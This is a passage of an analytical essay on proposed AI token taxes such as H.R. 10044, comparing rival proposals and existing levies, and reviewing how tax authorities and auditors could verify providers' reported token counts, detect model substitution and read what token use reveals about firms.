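The best argument for a fixed charge is that it stays the same when AI becomes cheap, which is when firms have the most reason to replace employees. But a charge that exceeds the price of the tokens would mostly push customers towards more expensive models or stop low-value uses. Legislators would have to keep lowering it as token prices fall, and they are often slow to change fixed rates. Congress, for example, has left the federal gasoline tax at 18.4 cents a gallon since 1993. A percentage tax needs no such updates, but it depends on a market price, which is hard to establish when the buyer and seller belong to the same corporate group.

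### The AI Tax and Work Protection Act

Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced H.R. 10044, the *AI Tax and Work Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2026), on August 6, 2026, with Valerie Foushee and Sara Jacobs. Its official title begins "To impose a tax on artificial intelligence token usage", but for most sellers it would be a tax on revenue.

The bill covers companies that develop, modify, transfer or sell access to large foundation models, which are general-purpose models that other products build on. It excludes some research and nonprofit uses, according to *AI Tax and Work Protection Act*, a summary from the legislation-tracking service PRIA. A company that deploys an open-weight model to cut workforce costs would pay the tax itself.

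Each year a covered company would calculate two amounts and pay the larger:

tax = the larger of p × V and q × (S + C)

- V is the fair market value of the tokens the company processed.
- S is what customers paid it for AI services.
- C is the value of certain transactions with related companies.
- p is 2 percent and q is 3 percent while unemployment is at or below 5 percent.

At those rates, the token part sets the bill only if 0.02 × V is greater than 0.03 × (S + C), which means

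V > 1.5 × (S + C)

If a provider sells all its tokens at market value and has no related-party transactions, V equals S and it pays 3 percent of its revenue. The token part determines the bill only when the company records less than two-thirds of its tokens' value in the other base. The table shows three companies that each process tokens worth $1 billion.

| AI revenue plus related-party transactions | 2% of token value | 3% of the other base | Tax |
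|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $20 million | $30 million | $30 million |
| $667 million | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million |
| $400 million | $20 million | $12 million | $20 million |

A company could end up in the bottom row if it gives a chatbot away and earns its money from advertising. It could also end up there if its customers pay a flat monthly fee and use tokens worth well over one and a half times that fee, or if it offers discounts of more than a third from whatever the Treasury accepts as market value.

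Casar gives a different reason for having two bases. In a New York Times interview excerpted in TaxProf Blog's *NY Times*, he said that taxing the higher of the two would stop companies from gaming the system by changing the definition of a token. Such changes would be a serious problem for a charge per token, but they matter much less here because the bill taxes the value of tokens, not their number. If a provider redesigns its tokenizer to produce half as many tokens and doubles the price of each, V stays the same.

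The token part is more useful as a minimum tax on AI services that a company gives away or sells cheaply, though this depends on which tokens count. PRIA's summary refers to tokens processed, but *Casar Leads Introduction of New Bill To Protect Workers* (2026), from Rep. Greg Casar's office, refers to the value of the tokens that companies sell. If only tokens sold counted, a free chatbot would add nothing to V, and the token part would rarely determine the tax owed.

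Fair market value is also harder to establish than a price on an invoice, because tokens sell at many prices. The bill leaves the Treasury to write the detailed rules with the Commerce and Labor departments.

#### The link to unemployment

Both percentages rise when U-4, a US Bureau of Labor Statistics measure of unemployment, goes above 5 percent. U-4 includes the officially unemployed and people who have stopped looking for work because they think there is none for them. *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself* (Huamani, 2026) reported that the official unemployment rate was 4.3 percent in June. U-4 is usually a few tenths of a point higher than the official rate, so the starting rates of 2 and 3 percent would have applied. The factor of 1.5 holds at higher unemployment only if the two percentages rise in proportion.

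U-4 suits the bill's purpose better than the official rate because it still counts a displaced analyst who gives up looking for work. But it doesn't distinguish causes of unemployment. The 2008 financial crisis and the 2020 pandemic both pushed the official rate to 10 percent or more, and a similar shock would raise the tax on AI even if AI had displaced no workers. Treasury could suspend or adjust the tax in an extraordinary national emergency. Employment could also deteriorate in ways that U-4 misses, for example if analysts take part-time work or retire early.

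The proceeds would go into a trust fund for a new Work Protection Administration in the Labor Department. The agency would make grants to states, cities, tribes, schools and nonprofits to hire people in 17 fields, including child care, housing and local news. The jobs would have to be full-time (at least 30 hours a week) and include health coverage and at least 12 weeks of paid family and medical leave. The bill would also authorize $20 million a year through 2031 for the Bureau of Labor Statistics to study AI's effects on work, including lower pay and shorter hours. The tax would apply to transactions starting one year after enactment.

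#### Revenue or profit

Casar's interviewer pointed out that many economists object to taxing what businesses buy to produce other things. These economists would rather raise the corporate tax, which lets firms use AI wherever it is profitable and then takes a share of the profit. Casar replied that AI use would grow along with unemployment, while corporate profits might have nothing to do with AI.

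Ramzanali makes a stronger argument for taxing revenue, at least for now, by pointing out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and pay no federal corporate income tax. A tax on their sales would bring in money immediately, but it would deepen their losses unless they passed it on to the insurer and other customers through higher prices.

Serena Booth, a computer scientist at Brown University who supports the bill, says it would raise little revenue if AI doesn't replace millions of jobs. The rates would stay low in that case, but the tax base might not be small, because AI sales can also grow when employees use AI to do more. The bill would tax those sales in the same way.

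Two Brookings economists, Elena Patel and Tracy Gordon, doubt that any AI-specific tax would achieve what its supporters hope. They warn that it would slow adoption and might not raise enough to help much with the national debt, Leddy reports in *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. They prefer a broader reform of taxes on capital. The insurer's case supports their point about revenue. At the starting rate, its provider would owe $90,000 a year on the $3 million in sales, about 3 percent of the $2.85 million in payroll and income tax lost with the analysts' jobs.

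### How the other proposals compare

Gabriel Weinberg, the founder of the search company DuckDuckGo, proposes a 10 percent surcharge on token charges. In *Start collecting an AI "token tax" now*, he says his company would support such a bill and pay the tax. Irwin, Wu and Barez also use 10 percent, but only to illustrate how their surcharge works. The table compares these proposals with the bill.

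| Proposal | Tax | Who pays it to the government | Exemptions | Stated purpose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 10044 | Larger of 2% of token value and 3% of AI revenue plus related-party transactions; rises with unemployment | Companies that develop or sell large models; some deployers of open-weight models | Some research and nonprofit uses | Create jobs and offset the tax advantage of automating |
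| Cuban | Under 50 cents per million tokens | Commercial providers | Open-source models; AI run on personal devices | Save energy; reduce federal debt or help workers |
| Amodei | About 3% of revenue from model use | AI companies | None specified | Redistribute gains |
| Weinberg | 10% of token charges | Leading AI companies | None specified | Build a fund for displaced workers |
| Irwin and colleagues | A percentage of the billed token price | AI companies, with compute providers reporting the amount | Business purchases; AI companies below a revenue threshold | Replace lost labor taxes; share receipts with countries where people use AI |

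Cuban's main argument is that a tax on tokens would reduce the load on the power grid by pushing companies to improve tokenization, caching and request routing. Palmer Luckey, the founder of the defense company Anduril, answered that companies already have enough reason to be efficient because they pay for the computing. He also objected that the tax would favor foreign models and lead the government to track all AI use.

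Luckey is right that the incentive already exists, though a tax would strengthen it. The larger problem is that token counts are a poor measure of electricity use, especially when software rereads text from a cache. A charge that counted cached tokens in full would not reward companies for caching, one of the improvements Cuban wants. A tax on electricity would serve Cuban's purpose more directly.

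Cuban expects the tax to raise about $10 billion a year at first. At 50 cents per million tokens, that would mean taxing 20 quadrillion tokens a year. Google alone was processing more than 38 quadrillion a year worldwide at its May 2026 pace. The estimate is therefore cautious unless the final rate is well below 50 cents or the tax covers only a small part of that traffic.

Axios wrote that Amodei's tax could raise trillions of dollars if AI advances as fast as he expects. A 3 percent tax would raise $1 trillion in a single year only if AI companies had $33 trillion in revenue, more than the entire US economy produced in 2025. Raising the same sum over ten years would still require average revenue of $3.3 trillion a year.

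By June 2026, Amodei was less specific about the tax. In an essay that month, he wrote that taxes on "relevant companies" or a higher capital gains tax could pay for a universal basic income if AI permanently reduced the demand for labor, Huamani reported. Anthropic has also listed automation taxes as a policy idea for a scenario in which AI causes measurable wage declines and job losses for large parts of the workforce.

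Weinberg wants to start collecting the money before anyone knows which workers will need help. It would go into a fund that Congress could by law spend only on displaced workers, and legislators would decide later how to distribute it. That way, they wouldn't have to design a benefit before knowing the size of the problem. The fund would be less secure than the word "lockbox" suggests, because a later Congress could change the law.

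He chose 10 percent to roughly match employers' payroll taxes, which he also puts at 10 percent. At that rate, the insurer would pay a $300,000 surcharge on its AI spending, compared with $1 million in payroll taxes on the analysts' $10 million in wages. The surcharge would therefore narrow the tax advantage of replacing the analysts but not remove it.

Irwin and colleagues would collect the tax where the customer is rather than where the model runs, so that countries without their own AI companies would also receive revenue. They would consider waiting to introduce it until AI profits reach "transformative levels", which is nearly the opposite of Weinberg's timetable.

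Their choice of a percentage tax also weakens their argument that a token tax, unlike a FLOP tax, stays the same as models become more efficient. The argument holds for a fixed charge per token, but under their percentage surcharge the tax stays the same only if the price does. If competition forces the provider to lower its price as its costs fall, the tax falls too.

### Taxes already on the books

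Chicago taxes remote computing at a higher rate than any of the percentage taxes above. Its personal property lease transaction tax applies to rented equipment and to payments for using a provider's computers over the internet. The city raised the rate from 11 to 15 percent in January 2026. The customer owes the tax, but the provider normally adds it to the invoice, files the return and sends the money to the city. If the provider doesn't collect it, the customer has to file and pay.

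Hosted inference appears to fit the description of leased computing, since the customer sends data to someone else's machine and gets a result back. If the insurer's claims department were in Chicago, the tax on its $3 million would be $450,000 a year, five times what its provider would owe under H.R. 10044. The tax also covers ordinary business software, so the city doesn't need to count tokens or decide what qualifies as AI, but its receipts reveal little about AI. The Chicago tax does show that a government can collect a percentage tax on cloud services through their sellers.

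Virginia's tax on data center electricity starts at the meter instead, so it falls on the data center, whichever customers or models it serves.

Representative Andrea Salinas, an Oregon Democrat, has proposed a federal bill, the Data Center Community Reinvestment Act (H.R. 10102), that would charge data centers with more than 1 megawatt of capacity 1 cent per kilowatt-hour. She expects it to raise $1.76 billion a year, which implies 176 billion kilowatt-hours of taxed electricity. The contract review uses about 7 watt-hours at the building's meter, so the tax on it would be seven thousandths of a cent. If all of the insurer's AI spending went on similar reviews, the tax would come to about $1,300 a year. A tax at this rate might help pay for a power grid, but it would do almost nothing to replace payroll taxes.

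### Where the bills stand

H.R. 10044 went to the House committees on Education and Workforce and on Ways and Means, and PRIA lists no roll call votes on it. Ro Khanna, a California Democrat, joined as a cosponsor on August 20. *A new bill would tax AI tokens to fund jobs* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic answered when asked whether they supported the proposed AI taxes.

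Other bills would tax the same companies in different ways. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, S. 4825, which would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and give Americans shares in them. In late September, Senator Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the Make AI Work for Americans Act, which would create a trust fund for workers (Office of Sen. Mark Kelly, *Kelly Introduces Bill to Make Sure Big Tech Pays Fair Share*, 2026). New taxes on AI and digital advertising at the largest technology companies would pay for the fund (Bramwell, *Tech Taxes Would Drive Sen. Mark Kelly's Labor-Focused 'AI Horizon Fund'*, 2026).

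Wyden's data center tax began as a white paper, with a draft bill planned for the autumn. The proposals from Cuban, Amodei, Weinberg and the Oxford researchers are not bills. None of the federal bills has become law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

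## How a reported count could be checked

A provider's software counts the tokens, and the provider writes both the customer's invoice and any report to the tax authority. An insurer that buys AI services sees the files it sent and the answers it received, but usually not the reasoning in between. The authority sees only the totals. Both therefore rely on the provider's count, which the provider can gain by misstating. A provider that charges by the token earns more by overstating the count to customers, and under a per-unit tax it owes less by understating the count to the authority. Irwin and colleagues design their audit for a company that does both at once.

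A false count does less harm under a percentage tax, because a provider that overbills customers also pays more tax. Accurate counts matter most for a per-unit tax and for a reporting duty meant to show how much AI an organization uses.

### Matching the two reports

The simplest check is to compare what the provider reports with what its customers say they bought. Suppose the insurer really uses 50 billion tokens a month at $5 per million, and the provider owes a tax of 50 cents per million.

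| Case | Tokens on the invoice | Tokens reported for tax | Insurer pays | Token tax | Do the reports match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest reporting | 50 billion | 50 billion | $250,000 | $25,000 | Yes |
| Provider pads the invoice and understates its tax report | 60 billion | 30 billion | $300,000 | $15,000 | No |
| Provider pads both | 60 billion | 60 billion | $300,000 | $30,000 | Yes |
| Provider and insurer agree on a lower count and a higher price | 30 billion | 30 billion | $250,000 | $15,000 | Yes |

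Matching the provider's report against the insurer's catches a provider that puts one count on the invoice and reports another to the treasury, because the insurer wants to deduct the full $300,000 from its profits and so has a reason to report it. A provider that inflates both documents goes undetected and still gains $45,000. The insurer can't count hidden reasoning tokens itself, so its report repeats the number on the invoice. The treasury loses no money in that case, but its records overstate the insurer's AI use by 20 percent.

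In the last row, the two companies save $10,000 and can split it. The insurer gives up nothing, because it still deducts everything it paid. The only clue is a price of $8.33 per million tokens instead of $5, which the companies could explain as a better model or faster service.

Hiding the payment itself is less attractive. If the two companies leave $100,000 off the books, the insurer loses a deduction worth $21,000 at the 21 percent corporate rate, while the provider saves $10,000 in token tax. If the provider makes losses and owes no corporate tax, it saves nothing else, and the two companies together are $11,000 worse off. A profitable provider would also avoid $21,000 in corporate tax on the hidden revenue, so the two companies together would come out ahead.

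A household can't deduct what it spends on a chatbot and has no reason to report the purchase. Irwin and colleagues would tax only final consumption, so their tax would fall on the customers whose records are least useful for matching.

### The three-stage audit

Irwin and colleagues would therefore have the law require the compute provider to log token use as well as chip time, while protecting users' privacy, so that the authority could compare those logs with the AI company's own report. The provider would carry out the audit, confirm the tax and report it to the government.

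But a company that only rents out machines normally sees chip time rather than tokens, and chip time sets only very loose limits on the count. Suppose 1,000 chips run the 70-billion-parameter model from the contract review for a 30-day month. They would handle about 0.5 trillion tokens if they only generated output and about 7 trillion if they only processed input. Cached tokens could raise the count further, since they take almost no extra time. An AI company could understate its count severalfold and stay within that range. For a closer check, the compute provider would have to record what happens inside its customers' servers.

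Compute providers also have a conflict of interest. AI companies are among their largest customers, and Amazon, Google and Microsoft have invested in some of these companies. If one company supplies both the chips and the model, Irwin and colleagues would apply the same duties to it, so it would be auditing itself.

If the outside check fails, the authority would charge a standard amount for the type of model, based on the average number of tokens it uses per run. An independent commission would update these norms. The idea comes from Norway's oil tax. Oil companies often sell to their own affiliates at prices the state has no reason to trust, so a public board sets a "norm price" and the state taxes the oil as if it had sold at that price.

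The comparison with Norway is limited because Norway replaces a doubtful price but still measures the barrels, whereas a token norm would replace the measured quantity. The number of tokens can vary widely even when the same model repeats the same task.

The norm would apply only when the reported count fell below some threshold, so providers could also avoid it by reporting a count just above that threshold. Suppose the norm for a contract review is 32,000 tokens and the threshold is 25,000. An agent that rereads the contract over 20 steps takes in about 600,000 tokens, but its provider could report 26,000 and avoid the norm. An honest provider whose model needed only 15,000 would be taxed on 32,000. The authority would also need a reliable count of runs, which the norm doesn't provide.

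Irwin and colleagues would have the law require AI companies to show outside auditors how their models generated the output, but only as a last resort, because companies would object to exposing their intellectual property. Auditors with the model, the tokenizer and the logs could recount the tokens. But Irwin and colleagues acknowledge that outside token checks and norm taxes are both "unsolved problems", so for now every audit would have to start with this inspection of the companies' models.

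### Tests for false token counts

Most technical research on token counts deals with overcharging. The same text can come from different token sequences ("Morocco" might count as one token or three), so a dishonest provider could report a longer sequence than the model generated.

Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and Gomez-Rodriguez (2025), in *Auditing Pay-Per-Token in Large Language Models*, developed a statistical test for this. An auditor sends the provider ordinary prompts and uses the model's own probabilities to estimate how many tokens it would normally use for each answer. The difference between the reported and the expected count is E. The auditor keeps a score that starts at 1 and updates it after every answer:

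new score = old score × (1 + λE)

Here λ sets how strongly the score reacts. If the provider is honest, E averages zero and the score does not tend to rise. The auditor flags the provider once the score passes 20, which limits the chance of ever flagging an honest provider to at most 1 in 20. For one small Llama model, λ was 0.07. If a provider added one token to every answer, its score would be multiplied by 1.07 each time and, without random variation, would pass 20 after about 45 answers.

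In the experiments, the test caught simulated dishonest providers within about 70 answers and raised no false alarms in 150 audits of each honest provider. But the auditor needs the model's probabilities, and getting them for a closed model would require something close to the inspection that Irwin and colleagues want to avoid. Artola Velasco and colleagues cite a partial precedent in the EU's AI Act, which lets authorities see the source code of high-risk systems when other checks are not enough.

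The test also checks only for counts that are too high. Reversing the sign of E would make it check for counts that are too low, but that would rarely catch a tax evader, because a provider that wants to report fewer tokens can leave whole requests out of its report instead of splitting words differently.

#### Hidden reasoning

Reasoning tokens are harder to check. *CoIn* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proposes that the provider convert its hidden reasoning into numerical fingerprints and commit to them in a hash tree, a set of linked codes that exposes any later change. An auditor then examines a sample to check the count, and uses small neural networks to assess whether the sampled reasoning is related to the answer.

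Sun and colleagues tested the method on reasoning from the open-weight model DeepSeek-R1. It detected up to 94.7 percent of cases when the padding was three times as long as the real reasoning, but only 40.1 percent when a tenth of the tokens were false. It can also wrongly flag honest providers, since the network that compares reasoning with answers rejected about 12 percent of genuine samples. The method requires the provider to cooperate throughout.

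In *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2025) instead trained small language models to estimate the number of hidden tokens from the question and answer alone. The table gives results for one model with 1.5 billion parameters.

| Type of question | Estimates within 33% of the true count | Average error on one answer | Error in the total |
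|---|---|---|---|
| General | 88% | 18% | 5% |
| Mathematics | 64% | 36% | 7% |
| Coding | 58% | 48% | 8% |
| Medical | 60% | 34% | 17% |

These estimates are too rough to settle a dispute over a single answer, but a tax authority cares more about the yearly total, where many of the errors cancel out. With an error of 5 to 17 percent, the method could expose a provider that reports half its tokens, but not one that leaves out 5 percent. Because it can also reveal counts that are too low, it is more useful for tax purposes than the other two methods.

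Its weakness is that the auditor learns from examples the provider releases. *Token Inflation* (Hoque, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that dishonest providers can defeat audits that depend on evidence the providers supply, including all three of these methods.

### Tests for a substituted model

To apply a norm charge or check prices against a list, the authority would also need to know which model answered. Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, tested ways to detect a provider that advertises one model and runs a cheaper one. Earlier researchers had used models' text to tell them apart with about 98 percent accuracy. When Cai and colleagues tried to distinguish four models from compressed versions of the same models, accuracy dropped to about 50 percent, no better than guessing. Another statistical test detected some complete substitutions but failed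 when the provider mixed in enough answers from the advertised model.

Auditors can mistake legitimate differences in settings for cheating. Providers choose how random a model's answers are and which hidden instructions it receives, and *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that they usually don't document these choices. In one experiment in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), an audit based only on text flagged a complete change of model 78 percent of the time and a small change in randomness 8 percent of the time. It also flagged 61 percent of cases in which the model stayed the same but switched between minimum and high reasoning effort. Customers routinely make that switch, so a tax authority couldn't treat such a flag as proof of cheating.

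Some companies serve a different model from the one they advertise. Lin, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Behavioral Consistency and Transparency Analysis on Large Language Model API Gateways*, examined ten commercial gateways, which resell access to models from several developers. They counted tokens on their own machines, calculated the expected charge from the published prices and compared it with the bill. They found undisclosed model substitutions and charges that differed from the announced prices. The study covers only resellers, but a reporting rule would also have to cover developers that sell their own models.

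### Random checks and signed receipts

An auditor doesn't need to check every request to catch widespread cheating. Guo, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *IMMACULATE*, send a provider requests that look like ordinary use and then demand a cryptographic proof of how it handled them. The proof confirms the computation without revealing the model. Suppose the provider cheats on a tenth of its requests, and each check on a false answer has only a 1 percent chance of exposing it. For a 95 percent chance of catching the provider at least once, the auditor needs

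N = log(0.05) / log(1 − 0.1 × 0.01) ≈ 3,000 requests

The number is the same whether the provider handles a million requests a day or a billion. The prototype slowed the service by about 1 percent. *DiFR* (2025) describes a related method that compares output with what the stated model should have produced, allowing for small random differences between chips. The method needs batches of 5,000 to 10,000 tokens to detect a wrong setup reliably, so it verifies the batch as a whole rather than each answer in it.

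These methods show whether the provider handled a given request as it claimed, but not whether it reported all its customers. To check this, an authority could open accounts under ordinary business names, buy some tokens and see whether the purchases appeared in the provider's yearly filing. If the provider left out a tenth of its customers at random, 29 such accounts would give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing. If it left out 1 percent, the authority would need about 300 accounts for the same chance. The test would work poorly against a provider that hid only customers it knew and trusted.

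Another approach, described in *Where Did My Tokens Go?* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026), is to have every company involved in a request sign a record of it. The customer's agent software, a broker that chooses the model and the provider that runs it each sign when they pass the request on. An auditor then matches every accepted request to exactly one receipt and recalculates the bill. The signatures and checks added less than a tenth of a second while a request was running. A typical request took about 19 seconds.

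The auditor rejected all 1,600 false bills in the main test. It also rejected all 500 bills in trials where the broker and the provider colluded, because the agent software had kept a signed record that contradicted them. When the broker, the provider and the agent software all kept the same false record, the auditor accepted all 500 bills. Better cryptography doesn't remove this weakness, which is the same one shown in the last row of the matching table. Signatures prove only who made a statement, so someone outside the agreement still has to hold a record that contradicts it.

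### What secure hardware could attest

Secure hardware could supply a record for checking a reported token count. A trusted execution environment is a protected area of a chip that the machine's operator can't secretly read or alter. It produces a signed statement, called an attestation, that identifies the program running inside. If the program includes the model and a token counter, the statement can tie a count to a particular model and request. Nvidia's recent data center chips include this feature.

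Cai and colleagues measured how much the protection slows a small Llama model on one Nvidia H100. It reduced the number of tokens per second by less than 3 percent with 64 simultaneous requests and by about 15 percent with a single request. The smaller loss is more relevant to commercial providers, which usually serve many customers at once. But Guo and colleagues cite an estimated loss of about 20 percent for the H100. They also point out that Google's and Amazon's own AI chips lack this protection, so providers that use those chips would have to redesign their systems.

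A signature from a protected counter can certify the length of a visible answer. But Hoque and colleagues warn that if the model runs outside the protected area, the counter would also certify reasoning that the model never produced. To rule that out, the provider would have to run the model inside the protected area too, or prove the computation in some other way.

Even a perfect attestation covers only the machine that issued it. A provider could run half its workload on unprotected servers and submit valid attestations for the rest. An authority would need to know which chips exist (a later section discusses chip registries) and require providers to account for how each chip's time is used. It would also have to trust the chipmaker instead of the provider. That may be better, since a chipmaker gains little from understating a customer's tokens, but a flaw in the chipmaker's design could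 make every meter unreliable at once.

### Evidence from existing taxes

Tax authorities have long relied on third-party records. In *Unwilling or Unable to Cheat?* (2011), Kleven, Knudsen and colleagues reported a field experiment on more than 40,000 Danish taxpayers, about half of whom the authority had chosen at random for thorough audits. Taxpayers concealed well under 1 percent of the income that an employer, bank or other third party had already reported, but roughly 40 percent of the income that only they reported. The same people often reported their wages honestly and hid side income, which suggests that the outside record mattered more than their character.

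In *No Taxation without Information*, Pomeranz (2015) studied value-added tax through two experiments with more than 400,000 Chilean firms. A business can reclaim the tax on what it buys from another business, so it wants an invoice that shows the full amount. Final consumers can't reclaim the tax. When the tax authority sent randomly chosen firms a letter warning of closer scrutiny, the extra tax came mainly from sales to consumers. Sales between firms changed much less, apparently because the paper trail had already discouraged cheating there.

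A token tax would have a similar gap between the insurer, which keeps invoices, and the household, which doesn't. The gap is probably smaller than in Chile because most people pay for chatbots by card, and American payment companies already report merchants' card receipts to the Internal Revenue Service. Those reports show money received, so they would be more useful for checking a percentage tax than a per-unit one.

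Outside records are less effective when they cover only part of the calculation. In *Dodging the Taxman*, Carrillo, Pomeranz and Singhal (2017) studied firms in Ecuador that the tax authority had notified of declaring less revenue than third-party records implied. Firms that amended their returns raised their reported costs by 96 cents for every extra dollar of revenue they declared. The authority could verify the revenue but not the costs, and it collected very little additional tax.

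A tax on tokens or gross revenue has an advantage over a profit tax because a provider can't lower it by inflating costs. But if business purchases are exempt, a provider could still lower its tax by labeling consumer sales as business sales, even if the authority had verified its total count. The research and nonprofit exclusions in H.R. 10044 create a similar incentive. The authority would need outside evidence of who the customer was as well as how much it bought.

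### Who should keep the log

A deployer's own log can contain more detail than its supplier's. JetBrains, for example, can see which engineer made each request, while a provider may see only the company's account. But the company that keeps a log can delete entries, route some requests around it or change what the log counts. The authority would usually find out only if the log didn't match another record.

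The supplier's log is better evidence than the insurer's own count because the supplier keeps it to get paid. An insurer that wants to appear to use little AI can't stop its provider from billing it. The provider may have its own reasons to misstate the count, but they differ from the insurer's, and the two would have to agree on a false version. A bank's record of the payment is less detailed but even more independent, because the bank gains nothing from the token count. If bank records show the insurer paying an AI provider $250,000 a month and its filings account for only $150,000, the authority can investigate the $100,000 difference.

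A company could make its own log more trustworthy by sending a cryptographic summary of it to an outside body every day. If the company later changed an entry, the log would no longer match the summary. But a matching summary wouldn't show that the entries were true or complete when the company made them.

Outside custody matters more as organizations hand their reporting to AI systems. Kleven, Kreiner and Saez (2016), in *Why Can Modern Governments Tax So Much?*, argue that large firms find it hard to keep false books because many employees know the real figures and any of them might tell the authorities. If the insurer replaces its bookkeepers as well as its claims analysts with AI, fewer people could notice false records or object to them. Some AI systems might refuse to falsify a record, but a company could change the instructions or switch to another model.

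Honest mistakes would also be harder to spot. If one AI system copies the provider's invoice into the insurer's accounts, and another uses those accounts to write the tax return, all three documents will agree even if the invoice is wrong, so they amount to only one source. An authority would learn more from the bank's payment record or a count from attested hardware, because neither is based on the invoice.

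## What the readings would show about an organization

An accurate count of the insurer's tokens would show how much AI it bought, but not what the AI did. A W-2 also leaves out an employee's job title and hours, so a tax authority can't tell from the form whether the employee settled claims or worked in the cafeteria. The table compares the payroll filings for the insurer's 100 analysts with an itemized invoice for the AI services that replaced them.

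| | Payroll filings | Inference invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Who did the work | Name and Social Security number of each employee | Name of the customer's account, sometimes with a breakdown by project |
| Cost | Each person's pay and withheld tax | Price, usually for each model |
| Amount of work | Number of employees; hours only in some places | Tokens read and written |
| Time | Pay by quarter or year; in Britain, by payday | Billing period; the provider's log has the time of each request |
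| Place | Home address and the state that taxes the wages | Billing address, which may be a head office |
| Kind of work | Usually nothing; a few US states ask for occupations | Name of the model |
| Who could contradict the company | Every employee on the list | The provider, on quantity and price |

British employers report normal weekly hours, but only in broad bands. A few American states, including Washington, collect hours for unemployment insurance. Even where hours aren't reported, a list of 100 employees puts a rough limit on how much work they did, since few people work more than 60 hours a week. An account with an AI provider has no comparable limit, because it could be running one agent or a thousand at once.

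The names matter most when something goes wrong. An investigator who suspects the insurer of rejecting valid claims can find the analysts, including those who have left, and ask who told them to do it. Employees can also check their pay on their own copy of the W-2, and they have a reason to complain if their employer underreports it, because they can lose Social Security credit. The AI provider can confirm how many tokens the insurer bought, but it has no reason to know how the insurer's managers decided to use them.

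### What an authority could infer

The amount of AI use is informative mainly when it is very low or very high. A company that spends $50 a month on AI has probably not handed a department over to it, and one that spends $250,000 a month depends on it for something. In between, the count means little because tokens per task vary so much. The insurer's 50 billion tokens a month would cover about 1.6 million contract reviews if the model read each contract once, but only 83,000 if an agent reread it at each of 20 steps.

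A company's token use can grow in step with its business. Xinhua's *Smart economy gains steam in China as token calls skyrocket* (2026) describes a data-services company in Guizhou whose daily use rose from just under 3 billion tokens in early January to nearly 12 billion in April. Its orders rose from under 70,000 to over 280,000 in the same period, so use per order was about 43,000 tokens at both dates. But use can also jump because the software has changed. The Chinese technology company Tencent said that its Hunyuan 3 model recorded 68 times more token calls than Hunyuan 2 in its first week, according to TechNode's *China's daily AI token usage tops 500 trillion as compute demand grows* (2026). The users' workload is unlikely to have grown that much.

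Timing helps most when an authority can combine invoices with payroll. If 100 analysts leave the insurer's payroll in March and its AI spending goes from almost nothing to $250,000 in April, the AI has probably taken over some of their work. But the insurer might instead have hired an outside claims firm and bought the AI for marketing, so the authority would still have to ask. The hour of each request is weaker evidence. A steady flow of requests through the night suggests no one is waiting for the answers, but it could come from an office in another time zone or a customer using the discount for work that can wait.

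An organization's choice of models may not show how difficult its work is, even though the best models cost far more. Many people never change the default. In ABC News' *A flex in corporate America, AI 'tokenmaxxing' fades* (2026), Jue Wang, a consultant at Bain & Company, tells the Associated Press that many companies use Anthropic's Opus models for everything, including emails. Other companies now have software that sends each request to the cheapest model able to handle it. A change in their mix of models may come from a new setting in that software rather than a change in the work.

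Comparing AI spending with payroll and revenue is more useful than looking at any of them alone. If a company's revenue holds steady while its payroll falls and its AI bill rises, it has probably replaced some labor with AI. If all three rise, its employees may be using AI to do more. The ratio of AI spending to payroll at a single moment is much less informative, because it can vary widely even when no engineer has been replaced. Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells the chips, said that an engineer who earns $500,000 should be using $250,000 in tokens. That is about 100 times Wang's example for a large company, which was $200 per developer a month, or $2,400 a year.

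The ratio also depends on who buys the inference. A software company that sells a claims-handling product would buy tokens for all the insurers that use it, so its AI spending might be several times its payroll. The insurers would record only a software subscription, even though the AI was doing their work.

### Token counts as a national statistic

China's government already uses token counts to describe its economy. *Surging artificial intelligence data usage reshaping economy* (Cheng and Hu, 2026) gives official figures for daily use of just over 1 trillion tokens at the start of 2025, 100 trillion by the end of that year and 140 trillion by March 2026. The March figure came from Liu Liehong, who heads the National Data Administration. By June daily use was over 500 trillion, TechNode reports. In July a spokesperson for China's National Bureau of Statistics (国家统计局, 2026) cited daily use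 in the hundreds of trillions when asked about new sources of growth.

These totals measure processing, not users or finished work. For a population of about 1.4 billion, 500 trillion tokens a day is roughly 357,000 per person. That is enough for 11 single-pass contract reviews per person a day, or just over half of one review by the agent that keeps rereading. TechNode mentions this kind of rereading as one cause of the growth.

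Liu said in November that his agency would improve standards for metering and billing tokens and for testing their quality, according to 每经网's *国家数据局：积极拓展词元服务应用场景* (2026), a Chinese financial news report. Common standards could make companies' figures easier to compare, particularly if they settled how to count cached text. They could also make the national total a better indicator of demand for chips and electricity. Neither use requires knowing what any one company did with its tokens.

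### Two firms with the same bill

Suppose two firms each have five employees and use the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One writes advertisements for online shops. The other handles purchasing for larger companies, and its AI agents approve payments and occasionally sign contracts with suppliers. At both firms, the model reads 10,000 tokens and writes 1,000 for each task, which costs 6 cents.

| | Advertising firm | Purchasing firm |
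|---|---|---|
| Payroll | 5 people, $500,000 a year | 5 people, $500,000 a year |
| Tasks per month | 200,000 | 200,000 |
| Tokens read | 2 billion | 2 billion |
| Tokens written | 200 million | 200 million |
| AI bill per month | $12,000 | $12,000 |
| Result of a typical task | A draft advertisement | A payment of about $500 |
| What happens next | Employees choose a few hundred drafts and discard the rest | The money leaves the client's account |

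The purchasing firm's agents pay out about $100 million a month. If the model makes a serious mistake in one task in a thousand, the advertising firm gets 200 bad drafts, and its employees probably throw most of them away. At the same rate, the purchasing firm makes 200 wrong payments, worth $100,000 in total. An authority with only the payroll filings and the invoices would see no difference between the two firms.

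Bank records would show the purchasing firm's payments, but not whether a person or an agent approved them. A contract might not appear in those records for months. An agent may use 6 cents' worth of tokens whether it signs a $50 million supply contract or drafts an advertisement for socks, because the price of tokens does not depend on what is at stake.

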